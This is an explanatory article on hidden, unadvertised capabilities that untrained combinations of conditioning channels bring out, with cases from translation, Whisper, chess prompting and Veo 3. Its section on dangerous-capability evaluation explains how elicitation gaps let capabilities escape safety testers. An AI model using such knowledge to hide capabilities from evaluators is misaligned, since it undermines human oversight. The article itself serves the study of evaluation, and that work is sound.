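# Unadvertised capabilities from combined conditioning channels in multi-task models

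## What conditioning channels are and how they can be combined

A *conditioning channel* is any separate input that steers the text, images, sound or video a generative model produces. Examples include task tokens (reserved symbols that each name a job), text instructions, images, voice samples and metadata labels such as star ratings. Many models take several of these inputs at once. A speech model may receive a recording together with one marker for the language and another for the task, and an image model may receive a caption and a reference picture. A *channel combination* is one particular setting of all the channels used together, and a *trained combination* is one that appeared in the training examples.

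Training examples rarely cover every combination of conditioning channels. The data may not exist, or nobody may have thought to collect it. Users can often try the missing combinations anyway, and occasionally the model performs an undocumented task that it wasn't trained to do.

### Conditional generation and multi-task training

Researchers write the general case as p(y | x, c₁, …, cₖ), the probability of an output y given a main input x and k channels. In a translation system, x is the sentence to translate and c₁ might be the target language. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) gives the one-channel form, P(y | x, z), where z is the control variable. The choice of which input to call x is partly convention, but x is usually the material to work on, and the channels determine what happens to it.

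An early language model shows the idea at its plainest. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a control code in front of each passage to mark its source or task. There is no separate main input here, so they write p(x | c), with x for the text itself. The model builds the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

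p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

Training raises the probability of each actual next token, given the tokens before it and the code. For example, after the words "A knife", the model writes about a scream and a weeping spider when given the code for horror fiction, and about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, when given the code for product reviews.

The formula yields some output for every setting of the channels, including settings absent from training. The output may not follow those settings, because conditional models put no hard constraints on their output, as *Neural Language Generation* points out.

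Multi-task training mixes examples of different tasks into one training set, and each example fills the channels its task needs. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper this way on 680,000 hours of audio. A transcription example has a recording, a marker for one of 99 languages, a transcription marker, and text in the language of the recording. A translation example has a translation marker in place of the transcription marker, and its text is in English. Another marker turns timestamps off, and some examples also include the transcript of the preceding audio. The language, task and timestamp markers alone allow 99 × 2 × 2 = 396 combinations. All 125,000 hours of translation data had English as the target language, but researchers later got the same model to translate into other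 languages.

Some training examples leave a channel empty, often by design. *Condition dropout* means randomly leaving out channels during training so that the model works with any subset of them. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the technique for image generation with a single condition. At each training step, a blank symbol replaces the condition with a fixed probability, so one network learns to generate both with and without it. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) adds that the choice to drop the condition must not depend on the example, because otherwise the blank symbol would carry information. With several channels, a developer can drop each one independently. This only adds subsets of the combinations already in the data, so dropout never pairs a given voice sample with a given instruction if no example contained both.

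### The two-by-two grid

Take an invented model with two tasks and two input formats. Its developer had data for three of the four pairings.

| | Typed text | Recorded speech |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | trained | trained |
| Translate into French | trained | empty |

Suppose a model's training covered translation and speech, but never the two together. If the model can still translate a recording when instructed to, its performance is *zero-shot*, meaning that it had no training examples of that task. (Radford and colleagues use the word more loosely, for tests on datasets that were not used in training, even if the task was.) This success is also a case of *compositional generalization*, which means success on a new combination of parts that the model learned separately. Each part must therefore appear in training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) met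 this requirement in its tests of image models by including every individual value somewhere in training, because otherwise a held-out combination would test an unfamiliar value and not an unfamiliar pairing.

*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) describes the same grid using coordinates. Training covers (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), but not (a, a). The number of combinations missing from training grows quickly with the number of factors. With ten on-off factors, training on the baseline and on each factor alone covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

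The model may fail on a combination missing from its training, though failure is often partial. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) reports on dialogue models that take an emotion and a dialogue act, such as asking or informing. With CTRL-style control codes, 43.15% of replies had the right act on trained combinations and 33.50% on new ones. Accuracy on emotion fell by about four points. Results also depend on the control method. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) describes a test in which one topic never appeared with a length instruction during training. A model that read its instructions as ordinary text before writing had little trouble with the missing pairings. With another method, FUDGE, accuracy fell by a large margin and the text was poor.

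The model may instead treat a new combination of conditions like a similar one from training. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024) describes how this can happen when a model is conditioned on sentiment, topic and tense together. The model may encode "positive, sport, present" close to "positive, sport, past", which was in its training data, and write in the wrong tense. The output can be fluent and correct in every other respect, so an evaluator who grades only general quality will mark it as a success.

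Keskar and colleagues successfully combined the code for a diet forum with their English and German translation codes. They got coherent translated text several lines long, although their translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner demonstration, with the grid built out of coloured shapes. The researchers trained small image models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and asked for small blue ones. Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the trained classes, and which one depended on whether colour or size varied more strongly in the pictures. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs drew small blue circles with close to 100% accuracy, while the others still failed.

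### Two tests for an unadvertised capability

An *unadvertised capability* is something a model can do that its developer neither directly trained it to do nor documented as a function. A capability can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose the company behind the grid discovers that spoken translation works and adds it to the user guide. The capability passes the training test, because no training example taught the task, but it is now advertised. Suppose instead that the company had trained the model on 50,000 labelled pages of handwriting for a product it later cancelled, and had never listed handwriting as a feature. Customers who discover that the model can read their handwritten notes have found an undocumented capability, but it fails the training test because the company deliberately trained the model for it.

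The two tests require different evidence. Anyone can read the documentation, but the training data is usually secret. Data scraped from the web may also accidentally include examples of a task, so the word "directly" in the definition needs care.

### Capability and performance

In the circle experiment, the models in the failed runs may still have learned to draw small blue circles. Park and colleagues tested saved copies of the models in two other ways. In one, they exaggerated the colour input, making a slightly blue setting bluer. In the other, they added or subtracted the components for particular concepts inside the network. Both methods produced the right picture in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward, well before the ordinary instruction worked in any of them. With photographs of faces, the ordinary instruction still failed to produce women with hats after two million training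 steps, but the internal adjustment produced them. As the researchers acknowledge, these are small models and mostly toy data, so the results show that a model can have a capability the ordinary instruction doesn't bring out, but not how common this is.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Park and colleagues give the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording. A model's *capability* is what it can do under some workable setting, and its *performance* is how well it does under a given prompt.

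*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts a capability as present when the average score over a range of queries q and prompts p reaches a threshold, E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ, and small rewordings do not destroy it. This rightly excludes lucky successes, but the result depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. A skill that worked under only 4 of Whisper's 396 settings would almost disappear in an average over all of them, even though a user who knew those 4 settings could rely on it. For combined channels, it makes more sense to ask whether any combination brings out the skill reliably.

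A failed prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, because, as *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out, another prompt might have worked. A successful prompt can show that the capability exists, though the result needs repeating before it counts for much. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Common methods include better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites gains comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test measured and what better elicitation would have shown. This gap can be wide. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the independent evaluator METR in which elicitation made much more difference than the model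 version did on certain tasks for AI agents.

Repeated attempts are the simplest form of elicitation, and *pass@k* measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a 5% success rate per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

### Dangerous capabilities and the intended interface

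A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four kinds of risk that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The serious error in these evaluations is a false negative, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dangerous capability that exists but goes undetected. A capability in an empty cell could easily go undetected, because neither the training plan nor the documentation gives an evaluator a reason to look there.

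The *intended interface* consists of the channel combinations that the developer documents and offers to users. In a chat product, users can type messages and perhaps upload pictures or speech, while the company writes the standing instructions and filters inputs and outputs. A programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the model, opens more channels. Customers can typically write their own standing instructions, describe tools and adjust how the model samples its words. Some providers also let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Downloadable weights come with a documented prompt format, but nothing enforces it. Anyone who has the file can set any channel, documented or not, to any value, and can retrain the model.

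Users of a locked-down chat product can reach few combinations beyond the intended interface, but many more become reachable once the weights are public. Testing should cover the combinations people can reach. The European code requires evaluators to match both the elicitation skills of likely misusers and the expected context of use, and a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for fine-tuning during tests if the weights will be released. The same policy treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that providers should publish the conditions of elicitation along with the result, so that others can tell which methods were not tried.

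Evaluators have the most immediate use for this, since they cannot test every combination and often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the European code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers need it before release, while they can still close a channel or add a safeguard. Once a model's weights are public, they can no longer do either. It also matters to people who forecast model capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* notes that users and researchers have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release, so a forecast based on the published feature list may start too low. The AI Security Institute sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost proxy for future capabilities.

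## Documented cases in translation, speech and text models

### Google's multilingual translator

In 2016, almost every neural translation system handled a single language pair. Google supported more than 100 languages, so covering every pair this way would have taken about 10,000 models. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one model on several pairs. They left the network unchanged and added a token at the start of each source sentence to name the target language. The same English sentence should come out in Spanish or Japanese depending on the token. No token named the source language, so the model had to infer it from the words.

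Training covered only some combinations of source language and target token. To test a missing combination, the researchers trained Model 1 on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, and Model 2 on both pairs in both directions. Neither model's training data included Portuguese-to-Spanish examples, but both sets included Portuguese as a source and Spanish as a target. The researchers then gave both models Portuguese sentences with the Spanish token.

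They scored the output with BLEU, a standard automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also appear in a human translation, and it penalises output that is too short. Scores vary with the language pair and the test sentences, so they are mainly useful for comparing systems on the same test.

| System | Portuguese-to-Spanish training data | BLEU |
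|---|---|---|
| Model 1, zero-shot | none | 21.62 |
| Model 2, zero-shot | none | 24.75 |
| Two steps, through English | none | 30.91 |
| Dedicated Portuguese-to-Spanish model | all available | 31.50 |
| Model 2 after further training | about a tenth of that | 31.77 |

The team had expected the untrained combination to fail completely. It worked, although the better model still scored about six points below the usual workaround of translating into English first. Its practical advantage was speed, because one step takes half as long as two. The last row matters more for assessing a model's potential, because Model 2 slightly outscored the dedicated model after training on a small amount of direct data. A model with a mediocre zero-shot score can therefore become very good with a short training run.

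Model 2 also beat Model 1 by about three points with the same number of parameters. The improvement is surprising because Model 2's extra data was for translation in the opposite directions, from English to Portuguese and from Spanish to English. Johnson and colleagues explain the gain by proposing that the model had learned a form of *interlingua*, an internal representation of meaning shared across languages.

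Zero-shot translation worked less well between distant languages. From Spanish to Japanese, a larger model covering 12 language pairs scored 9.14 when translating directly and 18.00 when translating through English. Zero-shot translation could also work poorly between related languages. A model trained only on Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian paired with English scored 56.53 from Belarusian to Russian, but 16.73 from Ukrainian to Russian. Further training on direct examples, for 3% as long as the original training, raised these scores to 78.63 and 29.92.

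The researchers looked for the interlingua inside a model trained on English, Japanese and Korean. They recorded its internal vectors while it translated 74 sentences in every direction, then projected the vectors into three dimensions. Translations of the same sentence clustered together, regardless of language. The Portuguese and Spanish model shared representations only partially. Many of its zero-shot translations occupied a separate region, and these tended to score lower. BLEU tended to be lower the farther a zero-shot translation's vectors were from those for a trained language pair, with a correlation of −0.42 across sentences.

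When given a weighted blend of the Japanese and Korean target tokens, the model usually produced one language or the other, switching near the halfway point. With a blend of Russian and Belarusian, it translated one test sentence into Ukrainian over a narrow range of weights, although neither token specified Ukrainian. An evaluator who tested each token only on its own would have missed this.

Google's own researchers discovered and published zero-shot translation, so it met the training condition for an unadvertised capability but didn't stay undocumented for long.

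### Whisper's prompt and translation out of English

People outside OpenAI discovered the unadvertised capabilities of its speech model Whisper. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. The public cannot repeat the tests in which OpenAI noticed its closed model GPT-4o imitating users' voices.

Whisper has two halves. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into a sequence of vectors. The decoder then writes text one token at a time, using those vectors and a prompt. The prompt goes only to the decoder, so it can't change how the encoder represents the audio. Radford and colleagues describe a fixed order for its parts:

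1. The transcript of the preceding audio may come first, behind a marker of its own. It gives the decoder context for unclear words.
2. A marker opens the new transcript.
3. One of the 99 language markers names the language spoken in the recording. The model learned to predict this marker and can fill the slot itself, but a user can also set it by hand. If nobody is speaking, a no-speech marker takes its place.
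4. A task marker selects transcription or translation.
5. The optional marker for turning timestamps off comes last. Without it, the decoder writes a start and end time around each piece of text.

During data preparation, Radford and colleagues used an automatic detector to compare the language of each recording with the language of its transcript. If the languages differed, they kept the pair out of the transcription data, but used it as a translation example if the transcript was in English. English speech was therefore never paired with German text, apart from any errors the filter missed.

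| Recording | Language marker | Task marker | Text in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | transcribe | English |
| German | German | transcribe | German |
| German | German | translate | English |
| English | German | translate | no examples |
| English | German | transcribe | no examples |

A user who wants English speech turned into German text could try either of the last two rows. In *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that the transcription marker worked, although the translation marker looks like the obvious choice. Given English speech and instructed to transcribe German, Whisper wrote a German translation. With the translation marker, it wrote English whatever the language marker was, unless they restricted its vocabulary.

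During training, the translation marker always preceded English text, and the transcription marker always preceded text in the language of the recording. Each prompt breaks one of these patterns, and the documentation doesn't indicate which one the model will depart from. An evaluator who tried only the sensible-looking prompt would have concluded that Whisper couldn't translate out of English.

Peng and colleagues noticed the capability through an error. They were testing Whisper on conversations that mix Mandarin and English, and the model sometimes translated the English parts instead of transcribing them. In one transcript, the words "very tough question" came out in Chinese. Whisper was supposed to translate only into English, so they went on to measure the reverse direction in several languages. These are their BLEU scores for three of them, beside two systems trained for the task:

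| English speech into | Translation marker | Transcription marker | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.4 | 18.1 | 27.2 and 32.4 |
| Russian | 8.8 | 12.8 | 15.3 and 20.0 |
| French | 0.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 and 23.1 |

The German score rose from a useless level to about two-thirds of the weaker supervised system's. With the new prompt, the French score was higher than that of one of the supervised systems. The Russian score improved less because it started higher.

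Peng and colleagues also restricted which tokens the decoder could produce, so the prompt alone doesn't account for the results. For Russian, they allowed only Cyrillic script. The model could then no longer produce English, which probably explains why even the translation marker scored 8.8. German and French share an alphabet with English, so for those languages the researchers allowed only the most frequent tokens in each language's text, 40% for German and 50% for French. They chose these percentages using results on another translation dataset, so the setup relied on a little translation data even though the model's weights never changed. In separate tests with Arabic, Mandarin, Catalan and German, the new prompt generally did better with the restriction than without it. Larger versions of Whisper also did better than smaller ones.

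Section 2 of their paper wrongly gives Whisper's trained translation direction as English into other languages, while section 5 correctly gives it as other languages into English, in agreement with Radford and colleagues. The error matters because, if section 2 were correct, Whisper would only have been doing a task it was trained on.

Ma, Qian and colleagues at Cambridge later repeated the comparison for Chinese in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (2025), using English, French, German and Japanese speech. With the translation marker, all four languages scored about 1 BLEU. With the transcription marker, English reached 10.3 and the others between 15.7 and 16.8. The transcription marker worked even for French to Chinese, which is further from the training data than English to German because neither language is English. On a second set of English recordings, the score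 rose only from 1.8 to 3.8, so although the direction of the effect is well supported, its size can't be judged reliably from a single test set.

### Two language markers and a list of objects

Whisper's prompt has room for one language marker, which is a problem when people switch languages mid-sentence. By default, the model uses the marker of the more likely language. Peng and colleagues instead put a Mandarin marker and an English marker in the slot together, a sequence that never occurred in training. They tested this on two collections of Mandarin-English conversation: ASCEND, whose bilingual speakers have various Chinese dialects, and SEAME, whose speakers are Singaporean and Malaysian. The error rates below count wrong Mandarin characters and wrong English words together.

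| Test set | Default prompt | Two markers | Best supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCEND | 22.8 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| SEAME, mainly Mandarin | 38.2 | 32.7 | 16.6 |
| SEAME, mainly English | 65.0 | 47.6 | 23.3 |

The combination set a new record on ASCEND without extra training. It also made large gains on SEAME but remained far behind systems built for the task.

Whisper often mistook Singaporean and Malaysian English for Mandarin and chose the wrong marker, and much of the SEAME gain came from avoiding this error. On purely English utterances in the validation data, the error rate was 85.5% with the default prompt, 44.7% with two markers, and 33.8% with the English marker alone. On utterances that mixed the languages, two markers lowered the error rate from 43.2% to 38.4%. This smaller improvement is better evidence that the combination brings out a new capability. In one transcript,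 the default prompt turned the English word "research" into Chinese, but with two markers it stayed in English.

The result also depends on the model. *Adapting OpenAI's Whisper for Speech Recognition on Code-Switch Mandarin-English SEAME and ASRU2019* (2023) tried the same method on a smaller version of Whisper, with 244 million parameters rather than 1.55 billion. The paper reports that two markers gave the best result on the mainly English SEAME set but did worse than the official prompts on the mainly Mandarin one.

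In their remaining experiment, Peng and colleagues tried to use a video's images to help Whisper transcribe its speech, although Whisper has no image input. They took three frames from each video and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, to compare them with a list of about 10,000 common objects. They then put the names of the best matches in the slot that normally holds the preceding transcript. A cooking video might supply "yogurt" and "mayonnaise", which could help the decoder recognise those words in noisy speech.

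For Medium.en, an English-only version of Whisper, the list cut the word error rate on 508 difficult clips from 8.35% to 7.60%. It helped all four English-only versions and the three smallest multilingual ones, but hurt the three largest multilingual ones (Medium, Large and LargeV2). These three include the versions that translated English into German, Russian and French, so a model that handles one untrained combination well may handle another badly.

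Either size or multilingual training could be the cause. Medium and Medium.en are the same size, and the list helped only the English-only one, which points to multilingual training. No English-only version of Large exists to test this. Irrelevant object names are a less likely cause. In tuning tests on other videos, lists of up to 90 names did no harm, even though lists of 30 already contained many wrong ones.

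### Shared meaning in Whisper's encoder

To translate English speech into German, Whisper's decoder needs encoder vectors that carry the meaning of the speech as well as its sound. Ma and colleagues tested for this by searching across languages. They took a recording in one language and used only the encoder's vectors to look for the recording with the same meaning in another. Their similarity measure matches every moment of one recording, X, with the most similar moment of the other, Y, and then does the reverse:

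R = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵧ x·y

P = (1/|Y|) Σᵧ maxₓ x·y

SeqSim = 2PR / (P + R)

Here, x and y are the encoder's vectors for single moments, and |X| and |Y| are the numbers of vectors in each recording. Moments can match wherever they occur, so differences in word order matter little. Given an English recording, the search found the right French or German recording 80% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The weakest pair was Japanese to German, at 16.4%.

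Recordings with the same meaning often also share sounds. A sentence about the price of a boda-boda ride in Goma contains "boda-boda" and "Goma" in every language, so a search could succeed on those words alone. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) removed these cues in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*. They paired English, French and German with Mandarin and Japanese, filtered out sentences with names or loanwords, and had proficient speakers check the rest. This left 67 to 108 sentences per language pair. Search accuracy dropped noticeably but stayed well above chance in the encoder's last layers.

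Shim and colleagues also asked where the shared meaning came from. Whisper's training data isn't public, so they compared two open models that follow its design and are similar in size. One was trained to transcribe and translate, and the other only to transcribe. The translating model was clearly better at the search, especially in its last layers, while the other did only somewhat better than chance. The comparison covers only two models, and other differences in their training data could contribute to the gap. Still, it suggests that Whisper gets most of what it needs to translate out of English from learning to translate into English.

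The shared representation seems to lean towards English. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) examined two newer models, SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which feed the output of a Whisper encoder into a language model. The information passed between the two parts resembled an English translation or a representation of the meaning, whatever language the speech was in. Whisper's translation training is the likely cause, according to the study. *Does Translation-Enhanced Speech Encoder Pre-training Affect Speech LLMs?* (2026) notes that many leading speech models still reuse this encoder, which was trained to translate in only one direction. Evaluators of these models may want to test cross-language combinations even if the models' own training included none.

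Ma and colleagues built on the shared representation by freezing the encoder and training only the decoder on 428 hours of English speech with Chinese translations. Translation into Chinese improved from 10.3 to 29.1 BLEU for English speech. It also improved for French (15.7 to 23.0), German (16.8 to 24.0) and Japanese (15.9 to 19.2), although the new data contained no speech in those three languages. Translation into English got worse.

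They also tested Whisper on languages it doesn't support, giving it the marker of a similar language each time. With the Portuguese marker, its transcripts of Kabuverdianu, a creole spoken in Cape Verde, were poor, with a word error rate of 89.5%. Yet its English translations scored 32.6 BLEU, an ability that testing only transcription would have missed. Translations from Asturian, with the Spanish marker, scored 27.9. The method failed for Irish and Sorani Kurdish, which scored below 3.

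### Chess and game notation

The layout of a text prompt can also act as a conditioning channel. A language model has no separate input for layout, but layout influences what kind of document it continues. Chess became the best-known example in September 2023.

Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Slatton gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason, and expected the bot to reach about 1000 Elo. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The bot lost badly to an engine that searched only one move ahead. Slatton then tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a cheaper OpenAI model that continues a text instead of answering in a chat. This model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level rated 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton estimated its rating at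 around 1800.

Carlini published the full prompt a few days later in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). It imitates a game record in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess games. Header lines name the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The moves so far follow, beginning with something like "1. e4 e5", and the model writes the next one. The prompt contains no instruction to play chess. The model produced at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. Carlini suspected that the famous names and high ratings made little difference, but did not test this.

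The moves themselves mattered a lot. Carlini took positions from chess puzzles and generated alternative histories for them, using legal but absurd moves in which players gave away pieces for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles, even though the positions were the same. Carlini suggested that the model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and continued accordingly, or that it may have failed to track the position. If the first explanation is right, the history acted as a quality label that nobody had designed. The model's response to the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two, fits this explanation. The model copied the joke, as human players often do, instead of punishing it.

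Chat models could also play chess, but less reliably. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated ChatGPT's strength at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt, at a time when videos of its illegal moves were popular. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) measured the effect of the prompt more carefully. With prompts that nearly always produced output in the form of a chess move, the chat version of GPT-3.5 made illegal moves between about 5% and just over 25% of the time. The instruct model with a PGN prompt did so about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

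The same study then fine-tuned the chat model on good moves, using several prompt formats. Versions that received the game as one block of notation played much alike. Versions that received it as alternating chat messages still made more illegal moves, and none of the fine-tuned versions was as dependable as the instruct model. The study's original title presented this as a general limit of fine-tuning. A reader objected that GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge amounts of chess in this exact notation, and that more examples might have closed the gap. The later, narrower title better fits evidence from one model and one game.

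Commentators disagreed about the cause. Some thought chat training had destroyed an ability the original model had, and others thought the instruct model had seen more chess. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tried to recover the ability in GPT-4o, a chat model. Willison (2024) reports that giving the model three examples of positions with valid replies greatly improved its play. Having it repeat the whole game before choosing a move also helped. Chat training evidently hadn't destroyed the ability in GPT-4o, though the fine-tuning results suggest it may have made GPT-3.5 less reliable.

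Willison also points to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data included PGN games, and only those by players rated 1800 or higher. This doesn't prove what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. If its data was similar, chess differs from Whisper's translation, because the model would have been trained on game notation, and a chat about a chess position would be the unfamiliar combination. The ability would then be trained but undocumented. Either way, someone who tests only the chat window would miss the ability.

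More recently, *LLM Chess* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, played clearly better than other models, although many leading models of the time still struggled to finish games against a weak opponent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won a 2025 exhibition tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena. According to Chessdom, the models in that tournament had only text input, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal.

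Late in 2024, Willison wrote that no model from another company had shown any talent for chess. By April 2026, Google led both of the AI Chess Leaderboard rankings that Doroshenko (2026) lists in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Gemini 3 Pro was first in "Continuation" mode at 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in "Reasoning" mode at 1869. If the two modes share a scale, the best models were almost as strong when continuing a game as when reasoning about it.

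Good play in full games doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions, each with a single best move. It gives the model a compact description of the board with no game history, and allows up to a million tokens of output. When it was released in December 2025, leading models all scored below 40%. Two of five human players, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75% on samples of 20 puzzles. Epoch AI re-ran the models on a revised version in October 2026 and got broadly similar scores.

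The prompt still appears to matter for some recent models. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time when it had to work out the options itself, and 73% of the time when the prompt listed them. The paper's only named author is Claude.ai, Anthropic's AI assistant, so the figures need independent confirmation. Listing the legal moves also gives the model information it would otherwise have to derive, whereas PGN only changes how the prompt presents the game. The paper calls the results of leading models novice-level, which is much weaker than the April ratings suggest.

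## Documented cases in video and robot models

Video and robot models can take pictures as instructions. A video generator may use a still image as the opening of a clip, and a robot model may use a picture of how the kitchen should look once a job is done. Three recent models that accept pictures have performed tasks that, according to their developers, they were never trained on: Google's video generator Veo 3, the robot model π0.7 and the navigation model VLingNav. Researchers at the developers' organisations reported all three cases, so it matters how they measured the results and whether anyone else has checked them.

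### Veo 3 as a general vision model

Veo 3 generates video from a text instruction and an optional image that becomes the first frame. The obvious use is to animate a picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same two channels to give the model problems to solve. For example, to find the edges in a photograph, they supplied it as the first frame and asked for a video in which all the edges turn into black outlines and the objects then fade away. The solution is a frame of the resulting clip.

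The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used the public programming interface and did no further training. They generated 18,384 eight-second clips. Of these, 744 went into a broad survey of 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and 17,640 went into seven tasks that they measured more carefully.

For the survey, they watched the clips and decided which ones had solved the task. Results varied enormously:

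| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Draw the edges in a photograph | 11 |
| Complete a simple 4×4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 4 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Add colour to a photograph | 1 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. A single success in 12 is weak evidence of an ability, particularly when the researchers grade the results themselves. The success rate also depends on how strictly the clips are graded. When they asked for a video of someone retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, 11 of the 12 clips showed the person getting it out with a tool, but in 10 of those 11 the tool passed through the glass.

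For edge detection, one of the seven measured tasks, the researchers generated ten clips for each of 50 test photographs. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed edges and false ones. Veo 3's best score in ten attempts per photograph averaged 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist system. The comparison is slightly unfair to Veo 3 because it outlined leaves and tyre treads that the reference answers omitted.

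The segmentation test, in which the model marks out each object, used 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects. The score measures how far the model's coloured areas overlap with the true objects. Veo 3 scored 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana at 0.73, but only 0.66 when it asked for a white one. Veo 3's scores are for the best frame in any of ten clips. Those clips contain 1,920 frames, and picking the best one requires already having the right answer. The paper therefore presents the best-frame score as a ceiling on performance, and also reports a score for the last frame, which a user could find without knowing the answer. The last frame may be worse because Veo 3 tends to keep things moving after it has solved a task.

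In another test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, and a program counted them in the last frame of the video. Veo 3 got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures. Allowing ten attempts can make a weak result look strong, because the pictures held one to nine animals and random guessing would succeed within ten attempts 69% of the time. Veo 2, the previous version, did about as well as guessing.

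The maze results are more convincing because a lucky guess is much less likely. The first frame showed a maze with a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, and the prompt asked for the red circle to slide along the white path. A program tracked the red circle frame by frame and marked a clip as failed if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. If every maze were equally hard, the success rates per attempt would be about 14% and 1.5%, but mazes differ in difficulty, so the true averages are probably somewhat higher. Veo 3 could evidently solve small mazes, but a single attempt would usually fail.

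The form of the problem also affected which model did best. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text characters, but it fell behind on 9×9 mazes and generally struggled with mazes given as pictures. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones.

Extra attempts do not help with every kind of failure. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 was given images of one object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It could handle changes of colour and size. On reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing, because it tended to flip or turn the object along the wrong axis. When the researchers took the majority answer from several attempts, accuracy on reflections and rotations fell as the number of attempts rose.

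Veo 3 is a looser example of an untrained combination than Whisper, because pairing an image with a text instruction is an ordinary way to use it, and only the content of the images and text was unusual. Wiedemer and colleagues state that training did not explicitly include any of the perception tasks except removing noise, which is how diffusion models learn to generate images. They do not report searching the training data for examples of the tasks. Google's interface also passes prompts through a language model, which may have solved some of the problems, such as the Sudokus.

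### Outside tests of Veo 3 and newer video models

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about the same model. Five experts chose problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting, charts and medical images, mostly from existing tests of visual reasoning. They rewrote each problem as a video prompt, generated six clips from it, and graded the results as good, moderate or bad.

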